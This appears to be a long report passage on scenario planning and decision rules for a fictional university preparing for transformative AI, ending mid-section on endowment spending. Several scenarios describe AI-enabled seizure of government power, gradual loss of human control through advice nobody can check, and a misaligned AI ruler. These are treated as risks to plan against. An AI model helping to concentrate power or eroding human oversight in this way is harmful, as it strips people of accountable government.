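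Suppose Wexcombe's council wants any adult in its region to be able, by 2045, to earn a cheap qualification that employers trust. Employers would need to have used such qualifications for some years, perhaps since 2040. By about 2035, the law would have to let Wexcombe certify people it hadn't taught. Lawmakers would first want to see a successful trial, perhaps with nurses in 2030. So in 2027 somebody should ask the nursing regulator what evidence it would accept.

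### Four scenarios for Wexcombe

The council builds its main set of scenarios using morphological analysis, with three questions about the world at the end of 2035. Has transformative AI arrived? Do people still decide, or has the future become AI-decisive? Can many independent organisations run the most capable AI, or only a few?

| Transformative AI | Who decides | Access | What the council does |
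|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | People | Wide | Keeps it as *Cheap tutors* |
| By 2035 | People | Concentrated | Keeps it as *Three suppliers* |
| By 2035 | AI | Wide | Drops it |
| By 2035 | AI | Concentrated | Keeps it as *No appeal* |
| After 2035 | People | Wide | Keeps it as *Slow decades* |
| After 2035 | People | Concentrated | Merges it with *Three suppliers* |
| After 2035 | AI | Wide | Drops it |
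| After 2035 | AI | Concentrated | Drops it |

The council drops both futures in which AI decides before it has transformed society, since AI that weak is unlikely to take control of everyone else within nine years. It could still happen if a government used weaker AI to make itself permanent. If Wexcombe's country seemed to be heading that way, the council should put the concentrated version back.

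The set also leaves out the scenario in which transformative AI arrives early, AI makes the decisions, and many organisations have access to it. If hundreds of organisations could run equally capable AI, no single ruler could easily overpower them. People might still lose control gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, but that would probably take longer than the few years between transformative AI's arrival and the end of 2035.

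A late arrival is consistent with concentrated access. CFG has a similar scenario, Big AI, in which a few companies dominate although progress is only moderate. For Wexcombe, though, the main problem would be dependence on a powerful supplier, which *Three suppliers* already covers.

These choices have removed every scenario in which AI gradually comes to make the decisions. The loan runs until 2066, so the council extends each scenario past 2035 where necessary and borrows CFG's idea of giving a scenario two endings.

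*Cheap tutors.* Transformative AI arrives in 2032, and within two years any school or company can run it. AI tutors cost a few pounds a month and teach most subjects as well as Wexcombe's lecturers. By 2035 enrolment has halved to 9,000 and tuition income has fallen to £150 million. AI makes companies more profitable, so the endowment grows by half to £3 billion and its annual payout rises from £80 million to £120 million. The extra £40 million replaces about a quarter of the lost fees. Courts and elections work as before. The students who still come want laboratories and the company of other students, and some employers pay Wexcombe to test people it never taught.

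*Three suppliers.* Transformative AI arrives in 2033, but only three licensed companies can run it. By law, only universities may use it to teach for a degree, so Wexcombe still has 15,000 students, who pay £250 million. Wexcombe has dismissed half its lecturers. In 2038 its supplier raises the annual charge from £40 million to £80 million. The other two charge the same, and Wexcombe no longer has enough staff to teach without AI. In 2041 a court orders all three companies to cut their prices.

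*No appeal.* In 2034 a government gains sole control of an AI far more capable than any other. It uses the AI to run the army, the police and the tax office, then cancels the next election. Judges rule against the government, but nobody enforces their rulings. Wexcombe keeps its charter and its buildings, but the government gives out jobs without looking at degrees and chooses which debts to honour. The council still meets, though its decisions no longer affect anyone. The chemist Wexcombe hired in 2026 is 38, and her pension depends on a government she cannot vote out or sue.

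*Slow decades.* By 2035 AI marks most essays and drafts the board papers, but it hasn't transformed society. Wexcombe has 16,000 students and about £267 million in tuition income, so it can easily afford the loan. Transformative AI arrives in 2044. In one ending, the council has kept training people who can work without AI, and in 2055 it rejects the AI's advice to close the chemistry department. In the other, it stopped training them because the AI wrote better papers than they did, and by 2055 it hasn't rejected a proposal for nine years. By then universities, ministries and courts all depend on advice that nobody can check, so AI makes their decisions even though nobody seized power.

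The council could have chosen other figures, but the finance office needs some to calculate how each scenario would affect the loan and the pensions.

CFG considered giving its scenarios likelihoods but chose not to, because it wanted readers to understand each possibility instead of ranking them. Wexcombe may need to address likelihood, since people could easily assume its four scenarios are equally likely. On Ord's forecast, there is about a 60 percent chance that transformative AI arrives after 2035, yet only *Slow decades* is mainly about that case. The council wrote three early scenarios because they would affect Wexcombe in different ways, not because an early arrival is three times as likely.

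### How published exercises differ

| Exercise | Purpose | Method | Horizon | Do people lose control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARL and CNI | Help research libraries plan | Two axes | 2035 | Partly, in Autonomous AI |
| CFG | Help policymakers test policies | Nine yes-or-no factors | Up to 2032 | Yes, in an ending called Loss of Control |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Show governments which risks they neglect | Three factors, 30 combinations | 2030 | Yes, to one group or to a rogue AI |
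| Foresight Institute | Make hopeful futures concrete | Interviews and feedback | A timeline for each future | No |
| AI 2027 | Predict | One detailed story | Late 2020s | Yes, in both endings |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Recommend | One detailed story | 2040 | No, because a treaty prevents it |

The choice of scenarios depends largely on the purpose of the exercise. Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately favoured extreme futures because officials had neglected them, while the Foresight Institute chose two hopeful futures that people often mention but rarely describe in detail. The number of scenarios that end badly therefore reflects who wrote them, and for whom, more than how dangerous AI is.

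None of these exercises extends as far into the future as Wexcombe's loan, and only the libraries' set is mainly about institutions like Wexcombe. The council can use their accounts of AI, but it has to work out for itself what would happen to degrees and pensions.

A single detailed story can expose gaps that the short sketches in a set may hide. The AI Futures Project wanted to work things out step by step instead of relying on abstractions. Explaining how each government would catch the other cheating is much harder than writing that "governments cooperate". But the detail can also put readers off. In a forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader had always struggled to see who such scenarios were for and suspected that much of this one was too strange to persuade policymakers.

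### Whether scenarios improve judgement

Scenario planning is supposed to counter biases such as tunnel vision, but Abdelwahed and colleagues call the evidence for this mixed. Some of the better evidence comes from experiments with management students. Schoemaker (1993) found that students who worked through scenarios generally gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which probably helped, because people's ranges are usually too narrow. Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning made students less likely to be swayed by the wording of a choice.

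Phadnis and colleagues (2015) ran field experiments in which expert practitioners judged long-range investments. After using a scenario, the experts judged investments more favourably if they did well in it and less favourably if they did badly. Experts who judged an investment in several scenarios tended to prefer more flexible options. Wexcombe's council therefore has good reason to read all four scenarios before discussing the teaching building, because a council that had read only *Cheap tutors* might cancel the building at once.

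These experiments tested people's judgements over a short period. They didn't follow organisations for 20 years to see whether those that used scenarios made better decisions. Such a study would be hard to run, because well-managed organisations are probably more likely to use scenarios.

Scenarios can also mislead people, because vivid detail makes an event seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked other forecasters about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in relations. The second group gave a higher probability, even though two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen.

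The error grows with the length of the story. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from those before it, the whole sequence has only about an 11 percent chance. Schoemaker thought this bias could be useful in scenarios, because a vivid story about an unfamiliar future can offset people's overconfidence in the one they already expect. That may work for a council that finds *No appeal* unthinkable, but if half the members already worry about it a great deal, more detail could make their judgement worse.

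One simple safeguard is to attach probabilities to broad questions, such as whether transformative AI arrives by 2035, and never to a whole story. The council could also write a second story that leads to the same outcome. If it can easily think of a different way for a government to become permanent, the danger doesn't depend on the details of the first story.

### Scenarios that computers write

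Workshops are slow, and busy people rarely repeat them when conditions change, so researchers have tried to automate scenario building. Abdelwahed and colleagues built Polyscene, which uses a logic program rather than a language model. An analyst specifies the actors, what they want, what they can do and under which conditions. The program then finds every outcome the actors could reach within a fixed number of events and returns one story for each.

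Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the program on recent history. They gave it the relations between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States on 1 January 2021 and allowed five events. Six countries make 15 pairs, and each pair could end up at war or at peace, so 32,768 outcomes were possible. The program returned eight. Five pairs were at war in at least one of these, including all three that fought in the next five years: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States.

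Someone who picked five pairs at random would include all three about 2 percent of the time. But Abdelwahed and colleagues chose the countries and wrote the rules after the wars had happened, and a well-informed person in 2021 might have picked the same three. The stories are also less convincing than the outcomes. In one, Ukraine appeals to Iran for help and threatens Russia before Russia invades.

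A second trial, on disruptions to shipping, had similar problems. The program found that ships might divert from the Suez Canal, but missed the factory closures that followed in January 2024, because a story ending in a closure needed more than five events. It also found that ships might avoid the Panama Canal, but gave the cause as a blockage when it was actually drought. A factory that had prepared for a week-long blockage might have been badly unprepared for a drought that lasted months.

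Language models write much more readable scenarios, though Abdelwahed and colleagues warn that these often contradict themselves. The available studies mostly measure what readers think of the scenarios. For *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), researchers generated 8,356 scenarios about the risks of AI agents at work and asked 45 workers to each rate ten from their own occupation. The workers gave them an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 2.96 for originality. A language model that rated all 8,356 scored them higher for plausibility (4.81) and lower for originality (1.80). The originality scores matter more to a planner, who can easily think of plausible futures but needs some that challenge the council.

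*If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* (2025) covers a different kind of scenario, a short description of how someone would use a piece of software. Laypeople wrote 14 of the 25 best-rated descriptions, and they had a language model's help with 12 of those. The researchers couldn't show that the help improved quality overall, although many laypeople said it made starting easier. This suggests a modest use at Wexcombe, where a model could help a librarian or a student representative put a worry into words before the workshop.

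Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, argues that AI should support policymakers' judgement rather than replace it, because planning involves choosing which future people want as well as working out what might happen. Wexcombe also has a more practical reason to limit AI's role, because a council that let a model write *Slow decades* would move towards the ending in which nobody can check the AI's advice. The council would do better to choose the factors and write the stories itself, then ask a model what is missing.

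### Common faults

The best-known mistake is to treat one scenario as the forecast. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) presented AI 2027 this way. AI 2027 had encouraged that reading by calling itself a forecast scenario, and Kokotajlo, one of its writers, predicted in an interview that AI would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". A scenario can be a best guess and still be unlikely in most of its details. If those details turn out wrong, readers may also dismiss the danger it warned about.

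ARL and CNI try to prevent this by telling readers that the future will contain parts of all four scenarios. This advice is sensible for library staffing, but it fails when scenarios exclude one another. A court either can or can't overrule the government, so Wexcombe can't prepare for *Cheap tutors* and *No appeal* by planning for something halfway between them.

Planners also tend to list AI as one trend among many, although it could change most of the others. A typical university strategy might give a page each to birth rates, visas, energy prices, research funding and AI. Yet AI could reduce the number of foreign students who come to learn in English, raise the price of electricity, and lead funders to pay for computing instead of researchers. If Wexcombe treated these trends separately, it might expect overseas fees to replace the income from other students lost to AI tutors, even though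 AI could reduce both sources of income at once.

The hardest scenario to write is one in which the institution no longer matters. ARL and CNI asked how to achieve AI's full potential in research and which library roles would add value, which assumed that such roles would exist. But ARL's later summary of the Autonomous AI scenario comes close to the opposite conclusion, because AI platforms take over libraries' traditional functions.

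Wexcombe's set includes a grim version of this future, *No appeal*, but the council should also write a pleasant one. Suppose that in *Cheap tutors* everyone learns more than they do today and employers test applicants themselves. Wexcombe closes in 2041, and few people outside the university miss it. Someone would still have to pay its pensioners and keep the register of its graduates.

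## Choosing actions when the scenarios disagree

If Wexcombe's council knew which scenario was coming, it could easily decide whether to go ahead with the planned teaching building. In *Slow decades* the university would need the building, in *Cheap tutors* it would already have too many rooms, and in *No appeal* it would probably wish it had spent the money on something else. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes suggest that instead of asking what the long-term future will bring, planners ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests. The council can answer that question without agreeing on a scenario, but it needs a way to compare an action that does very well in one future with one that does fairly well in several.

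### Four kinds of action

A robust action does acceptably well in every scenario. Wexcombe could train two people in its finance office to check an AI's calculations, which would help in most scenarios and do no harm in *No appeal*. Business writers call the strictest kind of robust action a no-regrets move. *Strategy Under Uncertainty* (Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie) defines this as an action that is beneficial whatever happens, and gives cost-cutting as an example. Few actions meet this definition, and cost-cutting doesn't always. If Wexcombe dismissed half its lecturers to cut costs, it would regret this in *Three suppliers*, when the AI company doubled its price.

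An institution hedges when it accepts a small cost to limit a possible loss. Norway's State Reserve Fund is one example. A national library also hedges when it stores a printed copy of its catalogue.

An option is a small payment that keeps a choice open. Courtney and colleagues explain that when chemical companies aren't sure how well a new technology will work, they often buy the right to license it within a fixed period, or refit a few plants, instead of rebuilding everything. Wexcombe could pay a neighbouring farmer £200,000 a year for the right to buy a field at a fixed price until 2036. If it never needed the field, it would have spent £2 million on the option.

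A bet is a large commitment that turns out well in some scenarios and badly in others. A foundation that spent its whole endowment on AI safety by 2032 would be betting that transformative AI will arrive early. If Wexcombe built the whole teaching building now, it would be betting that students will keep coming for decades.

Bain's *A Strategy for Embracing Uncertainty* recommends that companies balance no-regret moves, big bets, and a third category that combines options and hedges. A council should probably treat options and hedges separately, because a hedge protects against a loss it already fears, while an option lets it postpone a decision it isn't ready to make. It should also be warier of big bets than a company should be. Shareholders can spread their money across many firms, so one failed bet needn't ruin them, but Wexcombe's pensioners depend on a single university for their pensions.

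### Wexcombe's building in three futures

The council is considering three ways to get more teaching space. It could spend £200 million on the whole building now, build about half of it on a site designed so that the rest can be added later, or lease rooms on short contracts.

To keep the calculation simple, the council combines *Cheap tutors* and *Three suppliers* into one mediated future. The slow future is *Slow decades* and the decisive one is *No appeal*. The table shows what each choice would be worth to Wexcombe over 40 years, in millions of pounds, after all costs and compared with adding no space.

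| Choice | Slow | Mediated | Decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | +120 | −80 | −150 |
| Build in stages | +80 | +20 | −60 |
| Lease | +20 | +40 | −10 |

All nine figures are invented, but there are reasons for their order. Building everything at once costs the least per room, so it does best if students fill the rooms. Building in stages costs more per room, so it earns £40 million less in the slow future, but Wexcombe can stop halfway. The rent on a lease includes the landlord's profit, but Wexcombe can leave.

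Expected value is the average payoff, with each future weighted by its probability. Suppose the council gives the slow and mediated futures a 40 percent chance each and the decisive future 20 percent. Staging then has an expected value of 0.4 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 − 0.2 × 60, or £28 million. Leasing has an expected value of £22 million, and building now has an expected loss of £14 million.

The 40 percent probability for the slow future is roughly consistent with Ord's forecast, though the right figure depends on how long the slow period must last for the building to be worthwhile.

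The council can also work out how far it would have to change its mind before the answer changed. Suppose the mediated future stays twice as likely as the decisive one. Staging beats leasing by £60 million in the slow future and loses to it by an average of £30 million in the other two. If p is the probability of the slow future, the two choices are equal when

60p = 30(1 − p)

which gives p = 1/3. Below one third, leasing is better. Building now beats staging by only £40 million in the slow future and loses by an average of about £97 million otherwise, so it comes first only if the slow future is more than about 71 percent likely. Council members who disagree about whether that future has a 40 or a 60 percent chance can therefore vote for the same plan.

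The choice between staging and leasing depends most on the £60 million gap between them in the slow future. If staging earned £65 million there instead of £80 million, the two would tie. An extra £6 million of building costs in every future would also make them tie, and large buildings often overrun by more than that. So the council should treat staging and leasing as about equally good on this measure. It is clearer that building everything now is much worse than either.

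Expected value also treats a large loss as the sum of many small ones. If Wexcombe lost £150 million, nearly two years of payments from its endowment, it might have to break other promises. Economists account for this by giving large losses extra weight before averaging, but then the council has to agree on the weights as well as the probabilities.

### Choosing by regret

A board that can't agree on any probabilities for the scenarios can use the minimax regret rule instead. An action's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best action for that scenario. The rule picks the action whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

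| Choice | Slow | Mediated | Decisive | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 120 | 140 | 140 |
| Build in stages | 40 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Lease | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Staging is clearly the best option under this rule. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) explains that public bodies like the rule because it doesn't need probabilities and follows a clear procedure, so a company that loses a contract can't easily claim favouritism. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) describes how Great Britain used it to decide how much electricity capacity to buy several years ahead.

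A cruder rule is to choose the action with the least bad worst outcome, which here is leasing. Suppose the three choices lost £150 million, £149 million and £148 million in the decisive future. Following the cruder rule would still mean leasing, and giving up £60 million in the slow future to save £1 million in the decisive one. Minimax regret avoids this mistake because it counts only the differences between actions. Anderson and Zachary compared the rules on simple problems with random costs, and minimax regret did about 4 percent better on average.

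Its best-known flaw is that options nobody wants can change the ranking. Suppose a council member who favours leasing persuades the others to drop "build now" because it did so badly. The best result in the slow future is now staging's £80 million, so leasing's largest regret falls from £100 million to £60 million. The same member then adds "no new space", which is worth zero in every future. That becomes the best choice in the decisive future, and staging's largest regret rises from £50 million to £60 million. Staging and leasing are now tied, although nobody has learned anything new about either. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms could manipulate a public decision this way, so the council should settle its list of options before anyone calculates the regrets.

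The rule is also very sensitive to extreme scenarios. For decisions about how much to build, Zachary proves that two extreme scenarios determine the answer under the cost curves planners usually meet. The others don't matter unless they become more extreme than those two. Wexcombe is choosing between three separate plans, so the proof doesn't strictly apply, but the same thing happens here because none of the largest regrets comes from the mediated future. Leasing could earn £60 million there instead of £40 million without changing the last column. A council that chose this rule to avoid arguing about the probability of *No appeal* would still have to argue about whether to include that scenario.

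Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise that uses whatever the members do agree on. Suppose they agree only that the decisive future is no more likely than either of the others. The council can then find the highest average regret for each choice under any probabilities consistent with that agreement. This is 40 for staging, 100 for leasing and 120 for building now. Staging is still the best choice, and the decisive future can no longer determine the result by itself.

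A deeper argument for using probabilities comes from mathematicians, who have shown that anyone whose choices follow certain reasonable-looking rules must act as if they had assigned a probability to every scenario. One of these rules, which minimax regret breaks, is that an option you reject shouldn't affect your choice among the rest. The result doesn't tell the council which probabilities to use, but the council can't avoid them without breaking at least one of the rules.

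### Testing a plan in thousands of futures

Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, uses computers to test plans in many more futures than a council could write. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe an early example by Robalino and Lempert, who studied when governments should add subsidies for energy-efficient technology to a carbon tax. They built a model of how people use energy and adopt technology, and found 1,611 plausible combinations of its uncertain inputs. They then narrowed these inputs to the five that mattered most for the decision and calculated the regret of each policy in each future.

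The tax and subsidy together did better when severe damage from climate change was at least moderately likely, and so was an economy in which new technology gets cheaper as it spreads or people learn from using it. The method's final step is to search the full range of possibilities for cases that would overturn the advice.

Wexcombe's finance office could similarly test the staged building against 10,000 combinations of enrolment, fees, rents, interest rates and the date of transformative AI. It might find that most of the failures had one thing in common, such as enrolment below 12,000 within five years of opening. The council could then discuss how to protect the building against that, which would be much easier than discussing when AGI will arrive.

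The method's developers write that it "does not determine the best strategy". They tend to recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing an action that is good enough across a wide range of futures. The choice then depends on what counts as good enough. Both staging and leasing are good enough in all three futures if Wexcombe can bear a loss of £60 million, but only leasing is if it can bear no more than £50 million.

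The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether this approach still relies on probabilities without calling them that. To say that a plan succeeds in most futures, you have to measure how many futures there are, and that measure looks a lot like a probability. If the finance office ran 9,000 futures with cheap AI tutors and 1,000 without them, leasing would look very robust because of how someone had set up the runs. They think the objection may have an answer, but the council should still ask how the office chose its 10,000 combinations.

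They also ask why anyone should accept a good enough action instead of looking for the best one. Part of their answer compares the method to approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Wexcombe could hold an actual approval vote on its plans. Members who fear different futures could each mark every plan they find acceptable, and the council could adopt the plan with the most marks.

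### Planning in steps

Dynamic adaptive pathways come from Dutch water management, where planners repeatedly had to redo their plans because new climate scenarios had replaced the old ones. They now start by asking under what conditions an action would stop working, then use scenarios to estimate when that might happen. For example, one flood defence might cope with a metre of sea-level rise and another with two metres, regardless of when the sea rises that far.

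For each point where an action fails, planners list the actions that could replace it. They draw the possible sequences like a metro map, with stations marking where the plan can switch from one action to another. The finished plan covers what to do now and later, how to keep the later choices open, and which signs to watch.

Suppose the first stage of Wexcombe's building suits a university of 12,000 to 18,000 students. The council would build the second stage if student numbers rose above that range, and rent the spare rooms to a hospital if they fell below it. To keep both choices open, it would get planning permission for both uses now and put the lifts and pipes where a second stage could connect to them. The second stage takes three years to build, so the council needs a sign of growth at least three years before the rooms run out.

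Pathways suit an AI-mediated future that gives some warning. They are much less useful once a future has become decisive, because the council may no longer be able to switch to another pathway.

| Method | Suits a board that | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Can agree on rough probabilities and survive the worst loss | A small error in one figure reverses a close result |
| Minimax regret | Must justify its choice in public and can't agree on probabilities | An extreme scenario or an unwanted option settles the answer |
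| Robust decision making | Faces a large decision and has a good model and people to run it | Members mistake a count of simulated futures for a probability |
| Adaptive pathways | Can act in steps and expects some warning | Change comes faster than the next step |

The methods can be combined. Wexcombe could calculate the first two in an afternoon, and since both rank staging first, it could use pathways to design the stages. Simulations would cost more, but not much compared with a £200 million building. Judgement alone would be a poor substitute, because even a table of invented numbers lets members say which number they think is wrong. Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie warn that managers whose usual analysis fails may abandon analysis and rely on instinct.

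### Whether to ignore decisive futures

Some members may want to delete the decisive column. Their argument goes like this:

1. In a decisive future, an AI or the people who control it settle what happens to Wexcombe.
2. Nothing Wexcombe does beforehand can change who gains control or what they want.
3. Nothing it does beforehand can change how its people, property and promises fare under them.
4. If every action does equally well in some future, that future shouldn't affect the choice between actions.

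Wexcombe should therefore plan only for the slow and mediated futures.

The fourth premise is correct, and both expected value and minimax regret are consistent with it. If all three choices lost £100 million in the decisive future, the council could ignore that future. Staging's lead over leasing would then grow from £6 million to £16 million, so the argument would affect the decision if it were sound.

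The first premise is true more or less by definition, but only from the moment someone takes control. In *No appeal* that happens in 2034. By then Wexcombe would have had eight years to spend its money well or badly, and a scholarship it awarded in 2029 would still have done some good. Building now does so badly in the decisive column partly because most of the money would have gone into rooms that students used for only a few years. But the decisive column is the least reliable of the three. A new ruler might cancel the university's debts, in which case borrowing to build would cost less than the table assumes.

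The second premise looks strong for one university, but it is weaker if many institutions act together while lawmakers can still impose checks. It is weakest for futures in which the outcome is settled gradually. In the bad ending of *Slow decades*, Wexcombe was one of the institutions that stopped training people to question the AI's advice. It could have continued that training without anyone's permission, although this alone would not have saved the ministries and courts.

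Whether the third premise holds depends on who rules. If the ruler is a misaligned AI with no use for people, Wexcombe's charter and title deeds will be worthless. A human ruler might find it convenient to leave a working university alone. About half of Germany's universities survived the Revolutionary period, though this doesn't show that anything they did beforehand helped. Clear legal documents and extra copies of the register cost so little that even a small chance that they'll help might justify them.

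The argument does justify the narrower conclusion that the council can ignore any future in which its choices make no difference, such as one in which everybody dies soon after AI takes control and Wexcombe can't change the chance of that. The council should keep the futures in which early action, legal standing or joint influence could still matter. These futures are also decisive, so the council can't use that label alone to choose which ones to delete.

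Talk of superintelligence can also stop people from planning at all, either because they find it far-fetched or because they think nobody could plan for it. If a council thinks it must either plan for superintelligence or not plan at all, it will not plan. Wexcombe would then be unprepared for the mediated futures, where planning is most useful, and even for the changes that would follow if AI stopped improving tomorrow and employers learned to use what they already have.

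### Acting too early or too late

People often argue that institutions should plan for transformative AI to arrive early because preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues describe both mistakes. If transformative AI came in the early 2030s and governments weren't ready, the harm could be severe. If governments prepared for that date and it came in 2050 instead, they would have trained experts and built ways to test AI sooner than necessary, but these would have been useful anyway.

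The case against early preparation is that it takes money from present problems. Hasty rules can also protect large companies from smaller rivals or discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to make. These harms are spread out and slow to appear, so people tend to underestimate them. The argument from unequal costs can also justify almost any amount of spending, because someone can always point to a catastrophe that a little more money might prevent.

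Wexcombe's figures partly support both sides. If the council builds everything, its regret is £120 million in the mediated scenario and £140 million in the decisive one. If it leases, its regret in the slow scenario is £100 million, so too much caution costs nearly as much as too little. The argument for early preparation is much stronger for cheap measures, such as an offline register, than for a decision that determines where thousands of students will learn.

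Sarma and colleagues say that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that also work well in easier ones. Their claim fits skills and information better than property. Leasing the building, for example, does best in the two harder scenarios and worst in the slow one.

They resolve the dispute by sorting policies according to how much each depends on when transformative AI arrives. Some investments are useful at any date, particularly people who understand AI and can test it. They last because they don't depend on one technical design. Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline. Strict safety requirements in the near term assume an early arrival, and waiting to see what happens to jobs assumes a later one. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to state these assumptions openly and revisit them. Sorted this way, some of Wexcombe's possible actions look like this:

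| Action | Time to complete | What it assumes about timing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a copy of the register offline | Weeks | Almost nothing |
| Train staff to judge AI systems | One or two years | Very little |
| Put up the whole teaching building | Four years | A late arrival |
| Replace half the lecturers with AI | Two years | An early arrival, and a supplier that stays cheap |
| Wait for graduate pay to fall before changing courses | None | Slow change, with enough warning |

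The second column matters because, as Sarma and colleagues admit, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts were right. They conclude that institutions should start at once and prioritise what they can do quickly. For Wexcombe, this favours the actions at the top of the table. Wexcombe need not abandon slower projects, because under Ord's forecast most of them have a good chance of finishing before advanced AI arrives.

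Different decisions also need different evidence. Sarma and colleagues want security measures to respond to what AI has been shown to do, even before the AI is on sale, while help for workers can mostly wait for measured effects on jobs. Wexcombe could protect its register as soon as tests show that AI can forge its certificates, and cut places on its accounting degree only when employers hire fewer accountants. But if AI replaced many workers at once, there would be no time to design a response after the figures came out, so Sarma and colleagues want governments to build the means of helping workers in advance. The university's version might be a one-year course for adults changing careers, which it runs for 50 people now and could expand to 500.

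### Shaping AI or adapting to it

So far, we have assumed that Wexcombe can prepare for the futures but can't change them. Rindova and Courtney (2020), in *To Shape or Adapt*, distinguish two postures that organisations take when they can't know the probabilities. Adapters respond to a future that other people make, while shapers try to make one that suits them.

An institution may shape the future without intending to. Anderson and Zachary note that some decisions make the outcomes they are suited to more likely, but leave this effect out of their analysis. If every university stops investing in its classrooms because it expects AI tutors to empty them, the classrooms will get worse and more students will choose the tutors. Wexcombe's choice alone has little effect on the country, but 100 universities copying one another could have a large one.

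Deliberate shaping makes most sense when an institution has something that the people developing or regulating AI need. Wexcombe has researchers who could test an AI system without being paid by its maker, and lawyers who could explain to a parliamentary committee what automated policing would do to the courts. Wexcombe and other universities are also a large customer together, and they could refuse to buy from a supplier that won't let them move their teaching materials elsewhere. Unless it works with others, Wexcombe should spend little on trying to change how fast AI improves or what foreign governments do with it.

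Joint action is hard to justify on Wexcombe's finances alone. Suppose 200 institutions each spend £1 million on research and public argument, and together they shift a tenth of a percentage point of probability from the decisive future to the mediated one. If Wexcombe has built in stages, it is £80 million better off in the mediated future than in the decisive one, so its expected gain is £80,000, far less than the £1 million it spent. It would get the same gain without contributing if the other 199 paid for the campaign. The campaign might still be well worth its £200 million if the council counts what people outside the university would gain by keeping control of their government.

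Whether it may count them depends on its mandate, the purposes that the law and its charter allow it to pursue. Wexcombe's charter allows spending on education and research, so the council could fund a study of how courts could check automated policing, but not advertisements for a candidate who promises to ban such policing. The council also could not pay for the study with the £1.2 billion that donors gave for other purposes.

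Other institutions have different limits. The trustees of a pension fund would need to show how a campaign helps their members. A church can speak about the moral limits of AI with few legal worries, as Leo XIV has done, but a national library may have to be careful about criticising the government that pays for it. Two boards could therefore accept the same forecast and rightly do different things. Even where the law allows a university to campaign, it may lose the trust of people who disagree, and that trust is part of why people seek its opinion.

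Shaping can also conflict with hedging. The chip company Qualcomm wanted the mobile phone industry to adopt its technology, CDMA. Also making chips for a rival standard would have protected Qualcomm if CDMA had failed, but it would have given possible partners a reason to doubt CDMA. Wexcombe would have the same problem if it asked parliament to require human teachers for every degree while negotiating to replace its own. The offline register and the rooms it could let to a hospital don't create this problem, because nobody would take them as a sign that the university had stopped believing in its case.

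## Endowments, pension funds and spending rules

Most of the actions Wexcombe is considering cost money, much of which would have to come from an endowment whose value AI could change. A stress test calculates how much an institution's current holdings would lose in a specified bad event. Norway's sovereign fund publishes one every year, and the latest includes an AI scenario.

### How Norway's fund tests itself

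Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* describes two methods. The first applies past crises to the fund's present holdings. If markets repeated their moves from May 2008 to February 2009, the fund would lose 29.8 percent. The second uses hypothetical crises, because the next crisis may not resemble any earlier one.

In "AI correction", one of four hypothetical crises, companies have spent huge sums on AI, but the spending fails to raise productivity and investors lower their growth forecasts. They expect less income from shares and demand a higher return for the risk of holding them. The losses spread as people who feel poorer spend less and companies struggle to borrow. Central banks respond by cutting interest rates, which raises the price of existing bonds.

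To quantify this story, the fund's analysts estimate how much it would change dividend growth, expected inflation, real interest rates, and the extra returns investors demand for holding shares and long-term bonds. They base these estimates on past episodes and models, and make sure the estimates are consistent with one another. They then estimate the resulting price of each type of asset and compare it with today's price.

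An example shows why the losses can be so large. A standard formula prices a share by dividing next year's dividend by the gap between the annual return investors want and the annual dividend growth they expect. If the dividend is £3, investors want 6 percent and they expect growth of 3 percent, the price is £100. If they now want 8 percent and expect growth of 2 percent, the gap doubles and the price halves to £50, although the company hasn't yet lost any income.

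The results below are for the fund's holdings at the end of 2025, in billions of kroner. The total includes cash and currency positions.

| Holdings | Value | Change | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 14,844 | −53% | −7,888 |
| Bonds | 5,655 | +10% | +582 |
| Property and other real assets | 853 | −16% | −133 |
| Whole fund | 21,286 | −35% | −7,439 |

In the AI scenario, the gain on bonds covers only about 7 percent of the loss on shares, and that gain depends on central banks being able to cut rates. In the other three scenarios, which involve rival trading blocs, a regional debt crisis and extreme weather, bonds fall along with shares. The loss in the trading-bloc scenario is 37 percent, slightly more than in the AI scenario. Several crises could also happen together, since a trade conflict might reduce the returns on AI investment.

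The fund's estimated loss in a similar AI scenario a year earlier was only 18 percent, according to a letter from Norway's central bank to the finance ministry (Norges Bank, 2026). The estimate rose partly because AI companies made up more of the market and partly because the analysts assumed a wider crash. The 35 percent figure therefore depends on the scenario they chose, and Wexcombe could lose more.

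Tangen (2026), in *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, told parliament that the fund had never been so concentrated. At the end of 2025, ten companies made up 21.3 percent of its shares, and seven of the ten were American technology firms. He also said the fund had earned 1,614 billion kroner in five years from America's seven largest technology companies.

Norges Bank advised against capping how much the fund holds in any company or sector, because hopes for AI also affect the prices of companies outside the technology sector, and a cap on one company stops working if the company splits in two. The bank also found that the fund would have earned less since 1994 with lower caps, though this is weak evidence about the future, because the largest companies did unusually well in that period. The bank suggested looking instead at whether the fund should gradually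 buy more assets that don't trade on stock markets.

### What a crash does to spending

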